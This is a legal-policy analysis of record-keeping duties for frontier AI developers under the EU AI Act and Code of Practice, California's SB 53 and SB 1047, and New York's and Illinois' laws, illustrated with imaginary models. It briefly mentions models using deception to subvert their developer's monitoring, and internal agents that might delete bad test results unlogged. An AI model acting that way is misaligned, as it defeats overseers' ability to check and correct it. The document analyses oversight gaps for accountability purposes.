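A decision record is written when a safety decision is made and shows who made it, on what evidence and over what objections. The Model Report covers the evidence well. It also covers the acceptance of remaining risk and the influence of outside evaluators, and the company must write down its reasons close to release.

The Report is weaker on who made the decision. A description of how the company decided would naturally mention a committee or an executive, but the Code doesn't expressly require names, dates or votes. The chapter also doesn't require the company to record objections to the release, the alternatives it considered or how much a delay would have cost. Alder's imaginary entry could be accurate even if two members of the release committee had voted to finish the larger test first.

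The phrase "key decisions" in Measure 10.1 could fill part of this gap. It covers decisions made long before release and decisions not to release a model at all, neither of which necessarily appears in a Model Report. But the company chooses which decisions are key and tracks them to show that it followed the Code, so it has little reason to preserve evidence of doubt. The company may also compile the material later, even though the recital on incidents warns that scattered information disappears. If a company records a decision only in a chat thread and deletes the thread after 90 days, it can't document that decision later.

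### Legal force and signatories

The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but Article 55 binds signatories and non-signatories alike. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

Providers that don't follow the Code must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission expects them to explain how their measures do so, for instance through a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

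The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in another way. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories, and the Commission's page doesn't explain the difference. Meta refused to sign, and the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

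The Commission's page still offers the code as published on 10 July 2025, and the AI Office has promised to review it at least every two years. In 2026, the European Union's amending regulation removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act, a binding measure that applies EU law in detail. According to the regulation's recitals, the codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act. Providers can still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had already confirmed that this one is adequate.

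The Office has also begun to request information beyond what signatories send it. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk.

### The paperwork objection

Industry commenters objected that drafts of the Code required too much reporting. They wanted companies to update the Framework and Model Reports only after major shifts in a model's risk, instead of on a schedule. They also argued that the drafts expected companies to give outside evaluators far more access than was normal in the industry.

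The drafters eased some requirements. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the key performance indicators, which would have measured compliance, and put the general model documentation into a single form. The final version of the chapter keeps the six-month updates but waives them if the model hasn't changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month. Small companies may give less detail, and any company may refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them. Duties are also lighter for a model that is no more capable or risky than one that has already been through the full process.

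The chairs and vice-chairs said in a statement accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had drafted the chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Because the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, they urged the Commission to raise it or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

This reply is more convincing for the largest developers than for one like Alder's. A leading developer has to run the tests and weigh the risks anyway to make a sensible decision, so much of the extra work is writing up the results. Alder is only about three times over the threshold and could be well behind the most capable models. Its developer would still have to produce a Framework and a full Model Report unless it was small, qualified for the lighter duties or persuaded the Commission that the model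 didn't belong in the category.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, have the opposite concern. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results independently. The AI Office can start with the random samples and its right to request more of them, whereas longer reports wouldn't solve the problem.

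## Frameworks, reports and unredacted copies under US state laws

The American state laws rely more on publication than the EU Code, whose signatories send their full safety reports to a regulator. A large frontier developer writes its own safety rules and posts them online, then posts a report on each new model. The state receives only reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use. New York and Illinois took most of their wording from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53.

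The imaginary model Alder is too small to be covered by these laws. Suppose its developer, which now has $800 million in annual revenue, trains a successor called Birch using 2 × 10^26 operations. Birch would be a frontier model, and the company would be a large frontier developer under all three states' laws.

### The framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

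1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
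6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The list doesn't include record-keeping. Item 4 comes closest to covering the decision to release a model, but it requires a description of the review process, not a record of any particular review. Birch's developer could write that a release committee examines all test results before launch, but it would not have to keep minutes of the committee's meetings.

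The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The frameworks in the two states cover the same ten subjects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. However, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles those subjects, so New York's Attorney General would have a better argument than California's against a framework that makes only general statements.

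### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report is short. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

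A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the longer document that many developers already publish with a model. The Illinois General Assembly also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily.

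None of the laws specifies how detailed a summary must be. Birch's developer might write: "We tested Birch for hacking ability. It crossed our first threshold without safeguards and stayed below it with them. One outside laboratory took part. Our release committee reviewed the results." That arguably covers all four items, but it omits how many attempts the testers made, how often Birch succeeded and what the laboratory concluded.

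The law's one limit on this brevity is a ban on materially false or misleading statements. A developer must not make them about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer must also not make them about its compliance with its framework. If the laboratory had advised against release, the Attorney General could argue that the sentence about its involvement was misleading. The developer would have a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

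### Internal use and incidents

The duty to publish a transparency report begins with deployment, which the laws define as making a model available to third parties for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. If Birch's developer uses the model only to write its own code, it does not have to publish a report. It must still send the state its regular summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the developer may replace the usual three-month schedule with another reasonable one if it notifies the Office of Emergency Services. In New York and Illinois, the state office must agree to the new schedule.

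Under this wording, a developer has something to summarise only if it has done an assessment. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, but the statutes don't fix how often it must assess them. A company that committed in its framework to one assessment a year might have nothing to summarise in three quarters out of four. The state would also hold only the summary, and no provision requires the developer to keep the full assessment.

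Incident reports cover a narrow set of events. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

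Only the last type of incident can happen before anyone suffers harm. If thieves copied Birch's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to file an incident report with the states. A signatory to the EU Code would have to report the theft within five days.

| State | Deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
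| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's "or" could cause a dispute over when the 72-hour reporting period starts. Suppose engineers see convincing evidence of an incident on Monday and a committee formally confirms it on Friday. The report is due on Thursday if the period starts with the evidence, but not until the following Monday if it starts with the committee's decision. The earlier date better fits the purpose of a 72-hour limit. Illinois avoided the problem by leaving out the formal determination.

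The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The laws don't require a root cause analysis, and they set no retention period for the logs and messages that an investigator would need to do one.

### What the five-year rule covers

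The only express retention duty in SB 53 applies when a developer redacts a framework or transparency report. The developer may remove information only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. Illinois has one more retention rule, which covers the report of the annual outside audit it requires.

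The transparency sections in California and New York contain no general duty to keep test data or internal deliberations. The five-year rule covers the redacted passage but not the evidence behind it. Suppose the draft of Birch's report states that the filtered model succeeded in 8 of 200 hacking attempts, and the developer redacts the figure. The developer must keep the figure for five years, but it may delete the 200 transcripts, the emails about whether 8 was too many, and the results of an earlier test that never reached the draft.

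The rule also applies only to information that was originally in the document. If a developer leaves a figure out of the summary, it has no redaction to explain to the public and no unredacted copy to retain. A company that wants to keep a number private therefore has a reason to write a vaguer summary, which leaves a poorer record than a detailed summary with redactions.

The statutes don't state when the five years begin. The natural starting point is when the developer publishes the redacted document, because the duty arises then. On that reading, if Birch launched in March 2027 and stayed on sale until 2034, its developer could discard the redacted text in March 2032, while customers were still using the model.

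### Enforcing a promise to keep records

Section 22757.15 of California's code, added by SB 53, allows the Attorney General to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The listed violations are failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaching its own framework. The list omits failure to retain unredacted information. The Attorney General could argue that a redacted report is "compliant" only if the developer keeps the hidden text. This argument seems weak because the clause penalises failures to publish or transmit, and the developer would have published a proper report years before deleting anything. The penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although the five-year rule does.

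A breach of the framework is a more promising basis for a penalty. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework, and the clause makes no exception for promises about paperwork. Whether this helps depends on what the developer wrote:

| Wording in Birch's documents | Could the state penalise deletion of test logs after three years? |
|---|---|
| Framework: "We keep the logs of every catastrophic-risk test for seven years." | Probably |
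| Framework: "We maintain appropriate documentation of our tests." | Only with difficulty, because three years might be appropriate |
| Framework: "Staff follow our records policy", which sets seven years | Possibly, if the framework makes the policy part of its own commitments |
| A separate internal policy sets seven years, and the framework doesn't mention it | No |

The developer could object even to the first of these. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a company might claim that storing old logs does none of those things. But the framework must also cover the governance practices that ensure staff carry it out, and without records it is hard to check whether they did. The state has the stronger argument, so a specific record-keeping promise in a framework should be enforceable, although a breach of the five-year duty that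 the legislature wrote is not directly punishable.

The developer could still amend the framework to cut the retention period from seven years to one, publish the change with a justification, and from then on delete logs more than a year old. The public would see the change, and deleting any of those logs before it would still count as a breach. Because a developer can be penalized for breaking its commitments, a cautious lawyer would advise Birch's developer to leave retention periods out of its framework.

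False statements give the state another basis for a case. If the company falsely announced in 2029 that it had kept every test log, as its framework required, the Attorney General could penalise it for the announcement. The good-faith defence would protect an executive who had reasonably relied on a mistaken report from staff.

The Attorney General would first have to find out about the deletion. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation of its transparency chapter. That chapter includes the five-year rule, so these employees could report a breach of the rule even though no fine would follow. Illinois has similar protections. New York's law has none, as Morrison Foerster notes.

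The penalty is modest. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court might treat the deletion of 50 logs as one violation or as 50.

The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lists the same failures as California's statute, but its fines for repeat violations are higher. Illinois uses New York's amounts and adds failure to have the annual audit carried out. It doesn't list failure to retain either. However, the Illinois auditor must check compliance with the whole section that contains the five-year rule, so missing text could appear in the audit report as a "material deviation". The California and New York statutes don't provide for a comparable check.

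### What SB 1047 would have required

California's lawmakers had passed a much stronger set of record duties a year earlier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, and to write a safety and security protocol instead of a framework.

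| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety rules | Keep a full copy, with the dates of revisions, while the model is available plus five years | Keep redacted information for five years |
| Tests before release | Keep tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, while the model is available plus five years | Publish a summary |
| Concerns that staff raise through the internal channel | Keep them, with the company's responses, for at least seven years | No retention period |
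| State access to the unredacted rules | Attorney General, on request | No express right |
| Senior responsibility | Annual compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | No equivalent |

Under the test-records clause, Birch's developer would have had to keep records of its hacking tests until 2039 if it withdrew the model in 2034. The records would have covered the method as well as the score, so an outside expert could have judged whether the tests were any good. But the developer had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible". It also didn't have to keep the model itself, so an investigator might have had full instructions for a test but no copy of the original Birch to run it on.

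The row on staff concerns shows that the drafters borrowed selectively. SB 53 kept SB 1047's anonymous internal channel, including the monthly updates to whoever raised the concern and the quarterly reports to officers and directors, but dropped the requirement to keep the disclosures and responses for seven years. Those files would often be the best evidence that someone had objected to a release, and SB 53 lets a company delete them once the quarterly reports are done.

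The signed statement would also have made it clearer from the records who decided what. The officer would have had to describe the materials they reviewed and how they checked compliance, and to assess the risk that the company's protocol would prove insufficient. If those materials included a bad result, the officer would have found it difficult to claim later that nobody had told them about it.

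The Attorney General could have sued over any violation of SB 1047, including a failure to keep records. The largest penalties would have applied to violations that caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million for a model that took $150 million of computing. A company that lost its test records without causing such harm or posing such a threat would have faced other remedies, such as a court order.

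SB 1047 also gave developers a reason to keep good records voluntarily, because a court could consider the quality and rigour of a developer's documentation when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. SB 53 creates no duty of care, so thorough records don't help a developer in the same way.

### New York's first version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that she did so only after the legislature agreed to amend it. The original Act resembled SB 1047. It required developers to keep their full safety protocols, and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was deployed plus five years. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives the retention period for documents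 about the protocol as five years, and adds that developers had to make unredacted versions available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division.

Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) reproduces the original penalty clause, which covered any violation of the section containing the developer's main duties, including failure to keep these records. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and, according to Morrison Foerster, $30 million for later ones. Birch's developer could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for deleting its test logs, even if it had published every required document and no one had been harmed. Under the amended law, deleting the logs would not breach any express duty.

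The amending bill removed the retention duties by repealing the whole article and substituting a new one modelled on SB 53, as the New York State Senate's copy shows. The change did bring some gains. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes a practitioner who considers the old protocol and the new framework similar in concept, with the framework placing more emphasis on risk assessment and mitigation. The new text also added quarterly summaries of internal risks.

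### Why the stronger duties disappeared

SB 53 seems to have dropped SB 1047's test records because they were part of a system of liability. A court would have needed detailed test records to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and SB 53 replaced that question with a duty to publish. Governor Gavin Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024 are a less likely explanation. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Those objections concern the bill's scope and don't explain why a later law should drop the records, and SB 53 still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations.

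Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, which criticised the New York bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism is fair for the duty to prevent "unreasonable" risk, but it applies poorly to the retention duties, which specified the documents, the period and the level of detail.

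The case for matching California is stronger. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the changes because they would reduce the differences between state rules and make expectations clearer for companies working in several states. If only New York required replicable test records, companies would need a separate process for that state. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that Hochul signed a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. New York would be less exposed to that federal pressure with a law that resembled California's.

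But New York chose to differ on incident deadlines, registration and repeat penalties, so consistency alone can't explain why it dropped the test-record requirement.

Critics of the amendments could point out that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it, as *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports. A more substantive criticism is that the states gave up the least burdensome part of the stronger laws. A large developer already runs these tests and must summarise them, so the extra work is mostly writing the method down properly and storing it. Without those records, the state has little to compare with the published summary if someone later questions it.

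One reasonable objection to long retention is that detailed records of how testers got a model to help with a weapon are dangerous, and thieves could steal them at any point in the 12 years a developer stores them. Another is that companies might test less if every bad result stayed on file for a future plaintiff. Theft is a reason to require secure storage, which developers need for their model weights anyway. The risk of less testing is harder to dismiss, though the original RAISE Act and SB 1047 both tried to limit it by requiring safety assessments as well as records.

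### Registration in New York

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must use the portal to register by 1 January 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the portal.

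The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer to file a statement listing its names and addresses, its major owners, and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did so in the previous five years. The statement need not include a framework, test results or a risk assessment. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pay a share of the office's costs.

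Registration does establish which developers the law binds. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so a journalist could check whether each has posted a framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links the deadline to fines of up to $1 million, but the penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of costs. A company with Birch's revenue would owe $365,000 in daily penalties for a full year without registering.

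New York is still building the staff to enforce the RAISE Act. DIGIT, the state's new AI oversight office, made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

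DIGIT could also require more than the statute now does. The amended RAISE Act authorises it to make rules and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. Retention is not among these examples. To make developers keep their test logs, DIGIT would have to rely on its general power to implement the Act, and a developer could object that the legislature repealed that duty in March 2026. A rule requiring developers to submit their test results would be easier to defend, because it would plainly be a reporting requirement, and the state would then hold its own copy.

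## Automatic event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires event logs only for high-risk systems, and the American state laws do not require developers to log what their models do in operation. An event log is a system's automatic record of what happens while it runs, whereas technical documentation describes how staff built the system. For a hiring tool, the documentation would give the error rate across 5,000 test applications, while the log would contain the score the tool gave one applicant on a particular day.

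The boundary between event logs and technical documentation isn't always clear. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, counts records of training experiments and dataset versions among the ways to meet the Act's logging rule, because they help engineers trace a bad output back to the training data. But these records describe how staff built the model, so they fit more naturally in the technical documentation.

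### What a system must be able to record

The rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
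- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

For most systems, the article doesn't specify which events to log or what to record about each one. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which presents an automated tool for checking compliance with the Act, treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. Most logs should probably include these fields, but the list is an interpretation and does not appear in the Act.

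Providers therefore have to work out which events matter for their own product. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into 488 questions for makers of hiring tools. One question asks which outputs or patterns the provider treats as signs of risk. Their examples include the systematic rejection of applicants from certain linguistic backgrounds and unexpected shifts in how the tool ranks people, neither of which would appear in a log that recorded only software crashes.

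The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. Logs of these systems must at least record:

- when each use started and ended;
- the database against which the system checked people;
- the input that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item lets an investigator identify the officer who confirmed a false match. Article 12 sets no such minimum for hiring tools, so a provider could argue that its log does not have to identify the recruiter who confirmed a rejection.

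### Who must keep the logs

Article 12 concerns what a system can record, while Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can override both articles. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

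Control is harder to establish when a product depends on another company's model. For example, a software firm might build a hiring tool on Birch, the imaginary frontier model from the previous section. The tool would send each application to the Birch developer's servers through a programming interface and receive an answer. A retailer would pay to use the tool on the firm's website.

| Company | Logs it would probably control | Duty to keep them |
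|---|---|---|
| Birch's developer | Requests reaching its servers, Birch's answers, the exact version that ran | None under Articles 19 and 26 |
| Software firm (provider) | Text sent to Birch and received back, scores, rankings, errors | Article 19 |
| Retailer (deployer) | Logs it can export from the tool or stores in its own personnel system | Article 26(6) |

If the retailer installed the tool on its own servers, it would control most of what the firm controls here. The law does not require the two companies to agree on who keeps a shared log, so a retailer could wrongly assume that its supplier was keeping everything. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects gaps in smaller deployers' evidence, including proof of monitoring and log retention.

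Birch's developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring tool, so it could delete its request logs after a month. The software firm can protect itself by saving every request and answer, but it can't log events that only the developer's servers record, such as an unannounced change to Birch. Punzi and colleagues warn that updates and outages in another company's model could lead to unfair scores, and suggest version control and monitoring for unusual outputs.

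The written agreement that Article 25 requires between the two companies could fill the gap by committing the developer to identify the exact version of Birch in each answer and to keep its own logs for as long as the firm does. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it had not done so by November 2026, according to Punzi and colleagues. Until it does, a small firm has to negotiate with a much larger supplier without a standard text.

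### The log of one rejected application

An applicant sends the retailer her CV for a store manager job. The tool reads and scores it and ranks it against the other CVs, and a recruiter makes the final decision. The log might contain the five entries below. Their columns follow the parts of a log entry suggested in a draft international standard, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* reproduces.

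| Time on 3 March | Source | Event | Data | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Upload page | Application received | Application 4417 for job 88; link to CV | Information |
| 09:14:06 | Birch 2.1, reading step | CV read | 11 years' experience; 14-month gap; page 3 unreadable | Warning |
| 09:14:09 | Birch 2.1, scoring step | Score given | 58 out of 100, using instruction set 7 | Information |
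| 09:14:10 | Ranking program | Not on shortlist | Rank 43 of 210; shortlist of 40 | Information |
| 16:40:31 | Recruiter's screen | Rejection confirmed | Reviewer R-12; 170 applications in one action | Information |

Article 26 requires the retailer to tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. The applicant complains that the tool marked her down for taking 14 months off to care for her child.

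The log shows that the tool could not read page 3 of her CV and scored her anyway. She finished three places below the shortlist, so a qualification on that page could have changed the result. The log also shows that the recruiter confirmed all 170 rejections at once, and it has no entry for anyone opening her application. The retailer would need other evidence to show that a recruiter had considered her individually.

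The second entry proves that Birch detected the gap, but not that the gap lowered her score, so her main question remains open. The software firm could test this by submitting the same CV with and without the gap, several times each because a model's answers can vary. It could do so only if it still had the CV and instruction set 7 and the developer still offered Birch 2.1. To find out whether the tool disadvantages carers in general, the firm would have to compare many applicants, and it may not know which of them are carers.

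The log also doesn't record why the firm allowed the tool to score people whose CVs it had only partly read. The reason for that design choice belongs in the technical documentation. The retailer may need both records, because Article 86 of the Act entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of certain decisions. Without the second entry, the retailer might tell the applicant in good faith that she had too little experience.

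It is debatable how much of this log the Act requires. The unreadable page seems clearly relevant to the risk of unfair rejection, but the relevance of the recruiter's entry is less certain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI make decisions together. It proposes also logging transfers of authority, points at which people could intervene, attempts to correct misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and the case of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed.

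*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the narrower claim that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that anyone could effectively oversee the decision, which Article 14 separately requires. This claim fits the Act's wording better. If the software firm left out the recruiter's entry, it might still comply with Article 12, but the retailer would find it much harder to prove that a person had exercised any oversight.

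### Draft technical standards

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the end of the comment period. The European standards catalogue lists both as unpublished, with target dates in May and June 2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

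If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Until then, they can use the drafts as guidance but gain no legal protection from them.

The international draft lists three kinds of events that should trigger a log entry. Some come from normal operation, such as errors, unusual inputs and user requests. Others come from automated monitoring, which may detect bias, an attack or a gradual change in the model's behaviour. The rest come from human oversight, such as a recruiter overriding a score. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that entries about errors should record retries, fallback measures and whether the system notified the user.

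The draft also requires the technical documentation to explain and justify how the provider chose the events to log. The documentation must cover the accuracy of timestamps, privacy constraints, retention policies and what the system does when its log storage is full. An inspector who found no warning about page 3 could therefore check whether the firm had considered unreadable CVs and decided not to log them.

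The European draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* interprets "traceability" in Article 12. Logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The hiring log arguably meets this test, although it doesn't show why the score was 58.

Two details of the European draft could strengthen the applicant's case. First, it counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. If the firm expected recruiters to open every application near the cut-off, the system could log that nobody opened hers. Second, if the harm from an identified hazard is irreversible, the firm must keep logs until it is possible to identify the harm and its source, which could take much longer than six months.

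### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using software tools and choosing many of the steps itself. Agents can also delegate work to other agents. Suppose the software firm replaces its hiring tool with three agents: one reads CVs, another checks applicants' work history online, and the third ranks the applicants. If the second agent confused an applicant with someone of the same name, the ranking agent's log would show only that it had received a negative report, even if each agent kept a perfect log of its own actions.

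*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) identifies a general problem with spreading responsibility for a decision across several agents. No single log captures the whole decision, and the evidence needed to reconstruct it is stored in different places. One remedy is to give each application an identifier that every agent must pass on and log. The draft international standard would require logs to connect related events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

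An investigator may also need to know who gave an agent permission to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that for high-risk agents, reconstructing the chain of authorisation becomes a legal obligation. It also notes that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability but leaves the technical design to companies, whose existing audit systems were not built for agents that delegate to each other. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a more specific, non-statutory standard from OWASP, a software security foundation, under which logs of security-critical actions should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

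Some agents run on a person's own computer. *Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider that controls the log, and that a person who runs an agent at home acts as provider, deployer and overseer at once. This overstates the burden on private individuals, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. But the paper is right that logs may be missing, because a company that sells such an agent has to keep only the logs under its control and may control none.

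### A developer's internal agents

The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) apply to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such. The developer of a model with systemic risk can therefore be subject to the Act's strictest model rules without having to log what the model does. The lack of a logging duty matters most inside the developer's own company, where agents may have access to the training code, safety tests and model weights.

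Suppose Birch's developer runs two groups of agents in its Paris office. The first group screens job applicants. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and recruitment is a listed area, so these agents would normally be high-risk and need logs. The second group writes training code and runs safety tests on Birch's successor. Neither task is a listed use or a safety function in a regulated product, so the logging articles don't apply. The law would not require the company to log the changes these agents made to the successor, or to record it if one of them deleted a bad test result.

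Other rules give the developer reasons to log the second group. If it had to report to California that a model had deceived it to get around controls, the agents' logs would probably be its best evidence. Signatories of the EU Code would also need such logs to reconstruct what happened after a serious incident.

Lawmakers could write a separate logging duty for agents that can change a frontier model, its tests or its security, instead of reclassifying them as high-risk. A developer could object to reclassification because these agents are research tools and the high-risk rules would impose much more than logging, which is a good reason not to reclassify them.

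### Volume, cost and privacy

The international draft states that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. It also states that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. A cautious company may therefore log everything and end up with more logs than anyone can read.

Logs are usually harder to review than to store. If 1,000 agents each took 10,000 actions a day and each entry filled 5 kilobytes, they would produce 50 gigabytes a day, or about 9 terabytes in six months. A frontier developer could store that easily, but it would need automated searches and alerts to review 10 million entries a day. Article 12 also covers only relevant events, and the draft lets a system log more often during a cyberattack than in normal use.

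*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much work it takes to install logging. The study followed a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles as it prepared for the Act, although its products were not high-risk. Two developers installed an open-source logging tool in about 32 person-hours. The team valued the tool because it let them trace errors that customers had described only vaguely, but the developers saw negligible value in the technical documentation beyond compliance.

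The study covers one company, and Jarvers was its governance officer. The 32 hours exclude maintenance and review, and the installation only partly met Article 12. Still, the study suggests that companies may resent logging less than other paperwork, because their own engineers use the logs. But the chief technology officer limited the installation work to a second day to protect a customer deadline.

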